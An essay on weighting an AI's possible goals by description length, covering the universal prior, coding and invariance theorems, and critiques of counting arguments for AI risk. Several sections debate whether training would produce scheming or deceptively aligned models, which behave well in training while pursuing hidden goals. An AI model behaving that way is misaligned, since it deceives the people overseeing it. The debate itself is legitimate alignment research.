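# Weighting an AI's possible goals by simplicity and description length

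## Counting possible minds and weighting them by description length

Many arguments that an advanced AI would have inhuman goals begin with the number of goals it could have. On this view, goals that suit humans are a tiny share of the possibilities, so an AI will end up with some other goal unless its makers aim it with great care. A rival approach gives each possible goal a weight that shrinks as the goal's shortest complete description gets longer. "The more black squares the better" then gets much more weight than a rule that would take many books to write down. The mathematics behind such weights is algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin started in the 1960s. A goal here is a rule that scores or ranks outcomes and that a computer program could in principle carry out.

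### The map of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, maps possible minds in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into one small dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually cannot differ very much in design. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than people but still recognisably persons. A larger volume of posthuman minds surrounds the ellipse, and the rest of the map contains every other possible mind. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He treats "what will AIs do?" as a trick question because "AI" covers everything outside the dot.

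Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices. Each choice doubles the number of designs, so there are at least $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, a number with about 301 million digits. The claim "every possible mind has property P" then has that many chances to be false, and the claim "at least one possible mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same argument about the larger space of all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less.

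"Chances" is a loose word here, because the designs are not independent coin tosses and some claims hold for every one of them, however many there are (that a billion binary choices suffice to specify it, for instance). The number is still a reason to be cautious about claims that all minds, or no minds, have some property. Arbital's entry explicitly leaves room for properties that most minds share, and its practical advice is rather hopeful, since someone who dislikes a property that usually holds can look for an unusual design that lacks it.

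### From a number to a probability

Inferring "an AI will probably have inhuman goals" from "most possible minds have inhuman goals" requires a further premise about how likely each mind is. In a lottery, most tickets lose, so any given ticket will almost certainly lose. This inference works because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. If the organisers painted one ticket's number on half of the balls, there would be just as many losing tickets, but that ticket would have a 50% chance of winning.

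*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) raises this objection to an argument about scheming, which is behaving well in training in order to pursue a different, hidden goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). According to the argument, a model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming, while a schemer can earn it with almost any long-range goal, since behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, on which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He concedes that this version is not especially principled.

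Belrose and Pope answer with a parody in which a neural network learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers. Among the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also gets more than half of the unseen problems right is so small that standard high-precision software cannot represent it. Yet trained networks do generalise, so training does not pick evenly among these functions. If it did, practically every such network would fail on new sums.

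The assumption that fails here is the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome equal probability when one has no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each procedure spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until one specifies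 the procedure.

A second difficulty is that there may be infinitely many minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software, which is a string of ones and zeros, so each mind corresponds to its own whole number. He then shows that there are infinitely many minds, because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and given the favourite number N + 1, and this can be repeated forever. Infinitely many minds cannot have equal weights that add up to one, because the total would be infinite if each had the same positive weight and zero if each had zero weight. Over an endless list of programs, the weights must therefore approach zero, but this doesn't determine how fast they fall or which programs come early in the list.

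### Bits, programs and shortest descriptions

Description length gives one definite way to assign the weights. A bit is a one or a zero, and n bits are enough to distinguish $2^n$ things. A program is a finite string of bits that a computer reads as instructions. The usual idealised computer is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that any other computer could run, with no limit on time or memory.

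The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x as the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U print x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program p in bits. A string of one million ones has a low K, since a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a K of about a million, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could exploit. Picking a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

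Giving each x a weight of $2^{-K(x)}$, or one half per bit, requires restricting which strings count as programs. If every string of n bits were a program with weight $2^{-n}$, the $2^n$ strings of each length would have a total weight of one, and the strings of all lengths together would have infinite weight. Mathematicians avoid this with a prefix-free code, a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. Hutter obtains such a set by having the machine read its input tape from left to right without backing up, and by counting as the program only the part it has read when it stops. If the machine stops after reading 010, it never reads the last digit of 0101, so 0101 is not a program.

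If each bit of the input tape is set by a fair coin toss, the tape begins with a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. No tape can begin with two different programs from a prefix-free set, so the probabilities of all the programs in the set add up to at most one. This result is called Kraft's inequality.

The same tape gives the universal prior, also known as algorithmic or Solomonoff probability. In the form that MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* has for finite strings, the weight of x is the probability that a tape of random bits begins with a program that makes U print x and stop:

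$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Every program that prints x contributes to the sum. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so the shortest program contributes most and m(x) is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. The weights of all strings sum to less than one because on some tapes the machine runs forever without producing a final output. Hutter likes the scheme because it combines Occam's maxim to prefer simple explanations with Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that fits the facts, so a complex hypothesis gets a small weight but never zero.

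### Three goals, weighted two ways

A toy case shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose outcomes are pictures made of black and white squares, and a machine recognises three goals.

| Goal | Program | Length | Equal weights | $2^{-\text{length}}$ | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the more black squares the better | 010 | 3 bits | 33.3% | 1/8 | 79.5% |
| B: the more black squares in the left half the better | 11001 | 5 bits | 33.3% | 1/32 | 19.9% |
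| C: a chessboard pattern with one corner missing | 1001110100 | 10 bits | 33.3% | 1/1024 | 0.6% |

No program in the table is the start of another, so the code is prefix-free. The weights add up to 161/1024, or about 0.157, and dividing each weight by that total gives the last column. Weighting by length makes A 128 times as likely as C, whereas equal weights would make them equally likely.

The figure of 128 comes from counting the results of ten coin tosses, of which there are 1,024, all equally likely. Of these, 128 begin with 010 and so select goal A whatever the other seven tosses are. Another 32 begin with 11001 and select goal B, and exactly one spells out goal C. Weighting by length is therefore also a way of counting, but it counts tapes (sequences of tosses) instead of goals.

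Many goals with long descriptions can together outweigh one goal with a short description. A single ten-bit goal has only 1/128 the weight of goal A, but the toy machine has room for several hundred ten-bit goals, and any 128 of them together have the same weight as goal A. Estimating how likely an AI's goal is to fall in some broad class therefore requires adding up the weights of all the members, because the simplest member alone may be a poor guide to the total.

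### What a goal looks like as a program, and why nobody can compute K

K is defined for strings, and goals are not strings. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, extends K to other objects by fixing a standard code for them and taking K of that code. For a goal, the natural code is a program that takes a description of an outcome as input and prints a score. Programs that print the same score for every outcome express the same goal, even if they compute the score differently, and the goal's complexity is the length of the shortest one.

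The length of a program that specifies a goal depends heavily on the format of its input. Suppose the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If an outcome is described as a list of particle positions, the program has to contain, in some form, an account of what makes a lump of particles a paperclip. If the description already includes the number of paperclips, the program only has to read that entry. Hutter's 2007 guide covers this with conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program for x when the machine is also given y. For an AI, an obvious candidate for y is its world model, its internal representation of how the world works and the concepts in it. A goal that takes a long program to specify from scratch may take only a short one given a rich enough world model.

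Even with the machine and the format fixed, no general method can calculate K. To be sure that the shortest program for x has 500 bits, one must rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without printing anything, and they might eventually print x and stop, or they might run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

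An upper bound on K(x), by contrast, is easy to get, because K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x. One can also run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. The recorded length never increases and eventually equals K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. In practice, people use ordinary file compression, such as the Lempel-Ziv method behind zip files, and treat the size of the compressed file as an upper estimate.

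Because of this lopsidedness, a short program for a goal would prove that the goal is simple, but failing to find one would not prove that it is complex. Centuries of failure might reasonably make one suspect it. We can still learn about typical cases by counting. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. So nearly all of the designs in the mind-space count need about a billion bits each, while the design that answers "no" to all billion choices needs very few. Equal weighting gives that design the same weight as any other, but the universal prior gives it astronomically more weight than a typical one. Yampolskiy proposes Kolmogorov complexity as a measure on mind designs for much this reason, and notes that nobody can compute it in general.

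### Did the older arguments count or weigh?

Belrose and Pope wrote as if their opponents had counted goals and weighted them equally. In the LessWrong discussion under their post, one commenter called this a straw man. He agreed that nobody should weight goals equally, and he doubted that an even spread over all goals makes mathematical sense if goals are functions from states of the world to real numbers. But he did not believe that any serious earlier argument had relied on equal weights. Nearly all of them had used words like "complexity" and "bits", which he took as a sign that the writers were trying to estimate how hard a goal is to specify in terms of some fixed world model. He had some reservations about that kind of argument too, because it assumes that the AI stores its goal in a separate place and requires a guess about how the world model represents things.

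Someone in the discussion replied with a counterexample. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in a talk on how likely deceptive alignment (roughly, scheming) is, had introduced simplicity by counting models. He sorted the models that behave well in training into three groups with religious nicknames. A Christ has exactly the intended goal built in, so there is essentially only one. A Martin Luther follows a pointer to the intended goal, as Luther followed the Bible, and there are several Luthers because there are several ways to point to the goal. A Pascal behaves well only out of fear of punishment and can care about anything, so there are a great many Pascals. Hubinger concluded that it probably takes fewer bits to pick out a Pascal. The person replying asked why it would matter that there are more Pascals, unless one assumes that the individual members of each group are about equally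 likely.

Hubinger argued elsewhere in the discussion that critics had counted the wrong things. Suppose a learner sees data points that lie on a straight line. A vast number of programs produce that line, because one can take the shortest and pad it with comments or other junk. Shorter programs leave more room for junk, so counting programs favours the line, just as counting tapes favoured goal A. Memorising seems more likely only if the line counts as one solution, set against the vast number of ways to memorise the points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. He argued that the weights come from flipping a fair coin, so they assume only indifference about each bit. A co-author of the post objected to the word "indifference" for a rule that favours short programs exponentially, and saw no reason why a result about Turing machines should carry over to neural networks.

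In another exchange, a sceptical commenter asked what the number of goals adds if one weights them by simplicity. The reply was that one multiplies the number by the weight, as in any calculation of probability. This is correct, as in the example of the 128 ten-bit goals, but it gives up the original appeal of the counting argument, which was that one could skip the weights.

Judging by the older texts, the historical claim seems to me half true. Yudkowsky's essay does mention bits, but only to show how large the space of possible minds is. Neither the essay nor the Arbital entry gives any mind a weight, which was unnecessary because their stated conclusion was about "all" and "none". Hubinger did mean to talk about complexity in his talk, but he slid into counting members of a group. Carlsmith had already noted that people sometimes present the strict counting argument as part of an argument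 from simplicity, and that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity is.

### What the weights leave to settle

Once each goal has a weight, the case for inhuman goals depends on two questions that can't be settled by counting goals. The first is whether simple goals hold most of the total weight, or complex goals are numerous enough to make up for their lower individual weights. The second is whether people would find the simple goals alien, if those do dominate.

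Yudkowsky and others hold that human values have no short specification, a thesis called "complexity of value". If possible goals are weighted by description length, a long specification would make an AI unlikely to arrive at human values by chance, while a short one would remove much of the worry.

The discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* includes a dispute over whether any encoding is privileged, so that "simple" means the same thing to everyone. One commenter imagined AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, with its goal set by a random bit string, weighted by length. He offered odds of 999,999 to 1 that the result would not be an agent bent on making anime cat-girls. The post's author shared the general intuition and conceded that some encodings look stranger than others, but suspected that no single encoding of goals is the right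 one. If so, the bet has no definite odds until the two agree on a machine to interpret the string.

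## Mathematical results on which goals a simplicity prior favours

If the two people arguing over AIXI's random goal agree on one universal machine, U, every goal has a definite weight. Nobody can calculate these weights exactly, but mathematicians have proved a good deal about how they are divided between simple and complex goals.

### Counting programs and weighting goals

Counting ten-toss tapes gave the three toy goals the same ratios as weighting them by length, and the two methods agree in general. If a goal's shortest program has 100 bits, then $2^{900}$ of the $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits begin with that program. This is a share of $2^{-100}$, and it is the same for longer strings.

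One complication is that a goal usually has many programs, and a string that begins with any of them selects the goal. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) has the example of a 50-bit string with three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer. Together these weigh five times as much as one shortest program. Longer strings might have more and more such programs, in which case the multiple would grow without limit and K would be a poor guide to the total weight m. Leonid Levin, and independently Gregory Chaitin, proved in the 1970s that this doesn't happen. Their result is the coding theorem:

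$$2^{-K(x)} \le m(x) \le C \cdot 2^{-K(x)}$$

The constant C depends on the machine but not on x. The left half holds because the shortest program for x contributes one of the terms that add up to m(x).

For the right half, *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses a second machine, V. It runs all of U's programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and keeps a running total of the weight each object has collected, rounded up to a power of one half. Whenever an object's rounded total rises, V reserves a new code word for it, two bits longer than the total alone would give (seven bits instead of five for a total of 1/32). An n-bit word takes up $2^{-n}$ of the code space, and the two extra bits keep the space reserved for each object below the weight it finally collects. The reservations for all objects therefore add up to at most one, so they fit in a prefix-free code. The last word reserved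 for x has at most $-\log_2 m(x) + 2$ bits. U can imitate V after reading a fixed preamble, so U has a program for x that is only a constant number of bits longer.

It follows that no goal gets a large weight from long programs alone, however many there are. If a goal had $2^{50}$ programs of 200 bits each, their combined weight would be $2^{-150}$, so a program of about 150 bits would also have to exist. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) gives the general rule that if k programs of length n produce an object, some program of length $n - \log_2 k$, plus a constant, also produces it.

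*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) makes a stronger claim, listed as a corollary, that all programs at least k bits longer than the shortest together hold at most a constant times $2^{-k}$ of an object's weight. This bound is correct for each such program individually, but it fails for all of them together on the usual kind of universal machine. A program can begin with the instruction "skip the next 1,000 bits". Writing 1,000 in a form the machine can read takes about 20 bits, and the skipped bits can take any value. So there are $2^{1000}$ padded programs, each about 1,020 bits longer than the shortest. Together they hold roughly a millionth of the shortest program's weight (less a constant factor for the instruction itself), whereas the corollary would allow practically nothing. The exact count in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) agrees. The coding theorem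 still holds, because all the padded programs together hold at most a constant multiple of the shortest program's weight.

In its strict form, the theorem applies only to finite objects that a program prints before it stops. A goal over a fixed, finite list of outcomes is such an object, because it can be written as a table of scores. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the table is infinite and the result is a little weaker. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports a proof by the mathematician Péter Gács that the strict version fails for machines that write endless output. The possible gap is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the description length itself, which is about two dozen bits for a description length of 8,000 bits.

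A commenter under Belrose and Pope's post connected the counting argument and the simplicity argument without any theorems, calling them "two sides of the same coin". A list of goals that runs through the dictionary from "aardvark" and "abacus" onward is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness". But "The goal is" is also a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". A machine with the shorter string would take as its goal whatever stray bits came next in memory. The shorter string fixes fewer bits of the tape, so more tapes begin with it.

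The calculation is correct, and it explains when counting goals is legitimate. The goals on the dictionary list share an opening and differ only in an equal number of free bits, so each takes up the same number of tapes. Goals that don't share an opening may take up different numbers. The argument also requires "read the next bits as the goal" to be a short instruction on the machine in question, and whether anything like this happens in a neural network has to be tested by experiment. The same commenter pointed out that the universal prior ignores how long a program runs. A prior that also penalises running time, known as a speed prior, would count against scheming, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The other person in the exchange replied that his remarks about simple goals had assumed that neural networks are closer to a speed prior.

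### A goal of 100 bits against a goal of 8,000

One estimate puts the size of human values at 8,000 bits. A simplicity prior gives a single 100-bit goal $2^{7900}$ times the weight of a single goal of that size, a factor with 2,379 digits. The constant in the coding theorem changes this factor a little, but almost no plausible constant would be large enough to cancel it.

The ratio doesn't show how likely the simpler goal is. A particular 100-bit goal has a weight of about $2^{-100}$, or one in $10^{30}$, so a random tape will almost certainly produce something else. As with the toy machine's ten-bit goals, what the tape produces depends on how many long descriptions there are.

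### How much weight lies on long descriptions

Each extra bit of length halves the weight of a single description and doubles the number of possible descriptions. These two effects would cancel exactly if programs didn't need extra bits to mark where they end.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* has a simple way of paying that cost. Write the string itself, put its length in front of it, and in front of that put the length of the length, with every digit doubled and a 01 to mark the end. For a string of 8,000 bits, the length in binary has 13 digits. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, which doubles to 11110011. With the marker, the overhead comes to 8 + 2 + 13 = 23 bits, so the program has 8,023 bits. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of this length, each with weight $2^{-8023}$, and together they weigh $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million. For a general length n the overhead is about $\log_2 n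 + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, so the total weight on length n is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\,(\log_2 n)^2}$$

We call this the slow code. In a halving code, by contrast, the total weight on all strings of a given length halves with every extra bit, so the weight of a single string falls by a factor of about four. The table shows the fraction of the total weight that lies beyond various lengths, counting from two bits up.

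| Descriptions longer than | Slow code | Halving code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 100 bits | 0.10 | about $10^{-30}$ |
| 1,000 bits | 0.07 | about $10^{-301}$ |
| 8,000 bits | 0.05 | about $10^{-2408}$ |
| 1,000,000 bits | 0.03 | about $10^{-301{,}030}$ |

Under the slow code, the total weight on descriptions longer than $N$ bits is close to $0.68/\log_2 N$. Squaring $N$ halves this weight, so going from 8,000 bits to 64 million only reduces it from 5% to about 2.6%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take a length of about $2^{700}$ bits. Under the halving code, almost no weight remains beyond the first few dozen bits. Both codes give longer descriptions less weight, but only the slow code gives complex goals enough total weight to be worth considering as a class.

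The universal prior gives each length at least about as much weight as the slow code does, up to a constant factor. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* has a theorem that about $2^{n-K(n)}$ objects have a complexity close to n, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n itself. The theorem averages over a small window of lengths because some machines have no objects of odd complexity. Each of the objects weighs about $2^{-n}$, so together they weigh about $2^{-K(n)}$. This is at least about the slow code's weight for length n, since K(n) is never much more than $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$.

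The slow code is only one computable scheme. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) states that the tails of any computable series with a finite sum stay below a constant times the tails of the universal prior. It follows that the prior's tail falls more slowly than any computable rate. Let g(N) be any computable quantity that shrinks steadily to zero. The differences g(N) − g(N + 1) form a computable series whose tail from N onwards is g(N), so the prior's tail is at least a constant times g(N). The same argument applies to the square root of g(N), which is also computable and shrinks steadily to zero. Since the ratio of the square root to g(N) grows without limit, so does the ratio of the prior's tail to g(N).

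In *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, Andreev (2017) studies the point beyond which less than $2^{-n}$ of the prior's weight remains. As n increases, this point moves out faster than any computable function, as does the largest number of marks that an n-state Turing machine can print before it stops. It also follows from a remark in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that the average description length under the universal prior is infinite. The slow code's average length is infinite too, even though 49% of its weight is on the four two-bit strings.

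These results don't determine the size of the universal prior's tail at 8,000 bits. The theorems hold only up to a constant factor, and on a machine that needs a long preamble before it can use an efficient code for lengths, the tail might be far smaller than 5% at any length of practical interest. An actual device also has finite memory, which cuts the tail off. The 5% figure applies only to the slow code, but it does show that complex goals can have substantial total weight even when each extra bit halves a goal's weight.

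### Why a class can outweigh its simplest member

Under the universal prior, the most likely single goal is simple, but simple goals do not hold all of the weight, so it doesn't follow that an AI with a random goal would want something very simple. The weight on complex goals does not make human values likely either, because infinitely many goals share it. Any one complex goal has practically zero weight, including human values if they take 8,000 bits. Under the slow code, for example, goals longer than 8,000 bits share 5% of the weight, and a given goal just past that length gets about $2^{-8023}$ of the total.

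A class can be heavy when all its members are light because describing a class is often much easier than describing anything in it. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* has the inequality behind this. For any computable probability distribution P over goals,

$$m(x) \ge c \cdot 2^{-K(P)} \cdot P(x)$$

where c is a constant. In words, a random tape may happen to begin with a description of P and then use its remaining bits to draw a goal from P.

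Consider goals of the form "the outcome should match this picture exactly", where each picture is a 100 by 100 grid of black or white squares. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ such pictures. Suppose the rule "treat the next 10,000 bits as the picture to match" takes 300 bits. Then the class has a total weight of at least about $2^{-300}$. A few pictures, such as the all-black one, are simple, but removing every picture that some program can shorten by ten bits or more hardly lowers this bound, because such pictures are rare. The simplest picture left still takes about 10,000 bits. The remaining class therefore outweighs a single 8,000-bit goal by a factor of at least about $2^{7700}$, although that goal outweighs a typical member of the class by about $2^{2300}$.

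The same argument might apply to human values. The goals that people could live with may be so numerous that they have a large total weight even if each has little. If a short rule picked out the acceptable goals, the inequality would give them a large total weight. But the complexity-of-value thesis denies that such a rule exists, since it would be a short account of what people find acceptable. The class could also have a large total weight without a short rule, if it included a large share of some simple class. Many of the picture goals may be harmless, for example. Whether an AI that wanted one particular picture would leave people alone depends on what it would do to get the picture, which can't be calculated from description lengths.

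### Opposite goals and empty goals

Given a program that scores outcomes, one can write another that runs it and negates the result. The new program expresses the opposite goal and is longer only by the instruction to flip the sign. Flipping the sign again restores the original, so the complexities of the two goals differ by at most a constant. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* gives the general result that applying a fixed algorithm to an object raises its complexity by at most a constant.

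If reversing a goal takes 30 bits, then a goal and its opposite differ in weight by a factor of at most about a billion, which is tiny compared with $2^{7900}$. On that scale, the prior gives about as much weight to human values as to a goal that ranks every outcome in the reverse order. An argument that human values are simpler than people think would therefore raise the weight of both, and choosing between them would require some criterion other than length.

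Flipping the sign is the most drastic short edit, but there are others. "Human values, but ignore everything that happens on Tuesdays" takes a few dozen more bits to specify than human values, and so does "human values, but only for people taller than 1.80 metres". Each edit of k bits produces a goal with at least roughly $2^{-k}$ of the original's weight. So even if a random tape happened to include a specification of human values, it could easily encode a damaged version of them.

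One of the shortest programs ignores the outcome and prints 0. An agent with this goal is completely indifferent, so it has no reason to prefer any action to another. Taken literally, then, the goal the prior most favours is something close to having no goal, which is inhuman but not very frightening. The commenter who linked counting with simplicity guessed that the simplest goal would be something like "blackness" and would obviously be badly misaligned. That guess makes sense only if one excludes indifference.

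Setting indifference aside is reasonable if the question is about AI systems that pursue something. Removing the indifferent goals and scaling up the remaining weights to restore the original total leaves the ratios between the other goals unchanged. The next simplest goals would probably depend on how the machine represents outcomes. They might be to prefer outcomes whose description begins with a 1, or outcomes with the longest descriptions. In the picture example, the equivalent might be "the top left square should be black". Such goals are short because they refer to the format. Their meaning in the world would depend on whoever designed the format, and there is no reason to expect people to care about it.

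The simplest goals therefore look alien, but making paperclips is not among them, because a machine that starts with raw bits needs a long program to define a paperclip.

### What is true of any prior at all

Some of this would hold for any choice of weights. Probabilities over an infinite list of goals must approach zero, as with Yampolskiy's infinitely many minds, so only finitely many goals can have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Any goal with a longer description than all of these must have a probability below one in a thousand. The same reasoning works for any other threshold.

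This argument does not depend on bits or Turing machines. Measuring complexity by the number of gears in a mechanical model of the goal would give the same conclusion, provided that only finitely many models have any given number of gears. The conclusion would also hold if the probabilities were shuffled at random among the goals. In this sense, "simpler is likelier" is a fact about adding up infinitely many positive numbers, and it does not support any particular measure of simplicity.

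The result is also compatible with a preference for complexity over any finite range. A distribution can give every 8,000-bit goal more probability than any 100-bit goal, and the probabilities can keep rising up to a million bits, as long as they eventually fall. It can also give 90% to human values and spread the remaining 10% over everything else. If human values take 8,000 bits to describe, the average probability of an 8,000-bit goal would still be minute, because there are so many such goals, even though one of them has 90%. And if an AI can hold only finitely many goals because its memory is finite, the argument doesn't apply, since equal weights over a finite list are consistent.

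Under the universal prior, a goal's weight halves with each additional bit in its shortest description, and every 8,000-bit goal, without exception, weighs at most a constant times $2^{-8000}$. Neither the rate nor the lack of exceptions follows from the arithmetic alone. Both depend on choosing to fill the tape with coin tosses and run the result on U, so someone who doubts that an AI's goal arises in any such way has no reason to accept them as a forecast.

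Some of the content survives that doubt, though. Read the inequality for P the other way round, with P as whatever process actually produces the AI's goal. If P gives a goal x a probability of P(x), then

$$K(P) \ge K(x) + \log_2 P(x) - \text{constant}$$

Suppose human values take 8,000 bits to describe and a training process produces them 90% of the time. Then a complete description of the process, including its data, must take at least about 8,000 bits. This holds for every computable process and doesn't assume that goals are generated by coin tosses. A process can be very likely to produce a complex goal only if its design or training data already contains that complexity.

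For an AI trained on a billion characters of text, which amount to billions of bits, 8,000 bits is a tiny requirement. But the inequality only sets a minimum, and a process that meets it need not produce human values. By this measure, the same text would also be enough to specify the exact opposite values.

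## Mathematical results on the choice of encoding

The weights in the previous section are all defined relative to one universal machine, U. Another universal machine would give different description lengths and might rank the goals differently. For any two universal machines, the description lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for every goal. This bound is often good enough for predicting data, but it is much less useful for ranking goals.

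### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c, which depends on the machines but not on x, such that every object x satisfies

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes one machine behave like another. U can run any program, so it can run an interpreter q that reads the rest of the tape as a program for V and runs it. Let p be V's shortest program for x. If the tape holds q followed by p, U prints x, so U has a program for x of length $\ell(q) + K_V(x)$. The interpreter is the same for every x, so its length can serve as c. An interpreter for U that runs on V gives the same inequality with the machines swapped, usually with a different constant.

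Writers on the subject tend to treat the theorem as justifying an arbitrary choice of machine. *Law without law* (2017), for instance, states a version of it for machines that write endless output, then fixes an arbitrary universal machine and defines everything else relative to that machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) add that the constant will be small for "reasonable" universal machines.

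How short an interpreter needs to be depends on the comparison. A 500-bit interpreter can change an object's weight by a factor of up to $2^{500}$, a number with 151 digits. If one goal is shorter than another on V, its lead on U can shrink by at most the combined length of the two interpreters. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a 100-bit goal that leads an 8,000-bit goal by 7,900 bits on V keeps a lead of at least 5,900 bits on U. But two goals that are only 20 bits apart may swap places, which turns odds of about a million to one for the first goal into a million to one against it. So the theorem preserves large differences in length between machines that can imitate each other using short interpreters, but it puts no limit on how long an interpreter may be.

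### A machine on which human values cost one bit

Let W be a machine that reads the first bit of its tape. If the bit is 0, W prints a full specification of human values and stops. If the bit is 1, W runs the rest of the tape as U would. W is universal because, after reading a 1, it can do anything U can do. Human values have a complexity of one bit on W, and every other goal has a complexity one bit higher than it has on U.

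A library machine is a more favorable variant that also lets the programs that follow a 1 look up the stored specification. The table uses the estimate of 8,000 bits for human values and assumes that reversing a goal takes 30 bits.

| Goal | On U | On W | On the library machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple goal | 100 bits | 101 bits | at most 101 bits |
| Human values | 8,000 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
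| Human values, reversed | about 8,030 bits | about 8,031 bits | about 31 bits |

On W, a random tape selects human values at least half the time. The last row also qualifies the earlier result that a goal and its opposite have descriptions of nearly equal length. This is true on U because a program for one goal can call the program for the other and flip its sign. W prints the finished specification of human values but gives other programs no way to use it, so a program for the reversed goal has to specify it in full. The theorem that the two complexities differ by at most a constant still holds on W, with a constant of about 8,000 bits.

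The construction does not favour human values over other goals. If the machine stored the goal of making anime cat-girls instead, the commenter who offered 999,999 to 1 against a random AIXI making them would lose at least half his bets.

Calling W rigged because its designer hid 8,000 bits inside it requires a standard of simplicity for machines, and Kolmogorov complexity gives one only after a reference machine has been chosen. Measured from U, the objection is correct, because an interpreter for W on U has to contain those bits. Measured from W, however, U looks simple, because an interpreter for U is the single digit 1.

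The trick works for whole distributions as well as for single goals. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a lemma that mixing any universal prior over environments with any other environment gives another universal prior, as long as the original prior keeps nonzero weight. The same construction works for goals. Suppose a machine reads ten random bits. If they are all ones, it runs the rest of its input as U would. Otherwise, it uses the following bits to draw a goal from some computable distribution P. This machine is universal, but it samples from P 1,023 times out of 1,024. So for any computable distribution over goals, including one that gives 90% to human values, there is a universal prior that differs from it by less than 0.1 percentage points in the probability of any set of goals. We can therefore predict almost nothing from the claim that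 an AI's goal comes from a universal prior unless we know which machine defines that prior.

### Why prediction can live with a bad machine

Solomonoff devised his prior for predicting sequences, and there the choice of machine does less harm. Suppose a program of k bits produces a sequence, and a predictor sees the sequence one bit at a time. The predictor starts with all programs weighted by length and discards each program that contradicts the data. It then guesses whichever next bit has more of the surviving weight behind it. Every wrong guess removes at least half of the surviving weight. The total starts at no more than one, and the true program's weight of $2^{-k}$ always survives. After n wrong guesses, therefore,

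$$2^{-k} \le 2^{-n}, \quad\text{so}\quad n \le k$$

The predictor makes at most k mistakes, however long the sequence is. Moving to another machine raises this limit by the length of an interpreter, so a 500-bit interpreter adds at most 500 mistakes, or 0.05% of a million guesses. Moving from U to W raises it by one. Hutter reports that for noisy sequences drawn from a computable probability distribution, the predictor's probabilities rapidly approach the true ones.

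The bound is of little use when data are scarce. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for the sequence on the chosen machine is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m mistakes. Hutter's list of open problems includes a famous example of this difficulty, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. In Hutter's version, one hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and the other is that they are green until 2020 and blue afterwards. The first is shorter in ordinary words. But if "grue" is defined as green until 2020 and blue afterwards, the second becomes "all emeralds are grue", and no emerald dug up before 2020 could decide between them. Emeralds are still green, so a predictor with "grue" built into its machine would have made a mistake by expecting a blue one, and then recovered.

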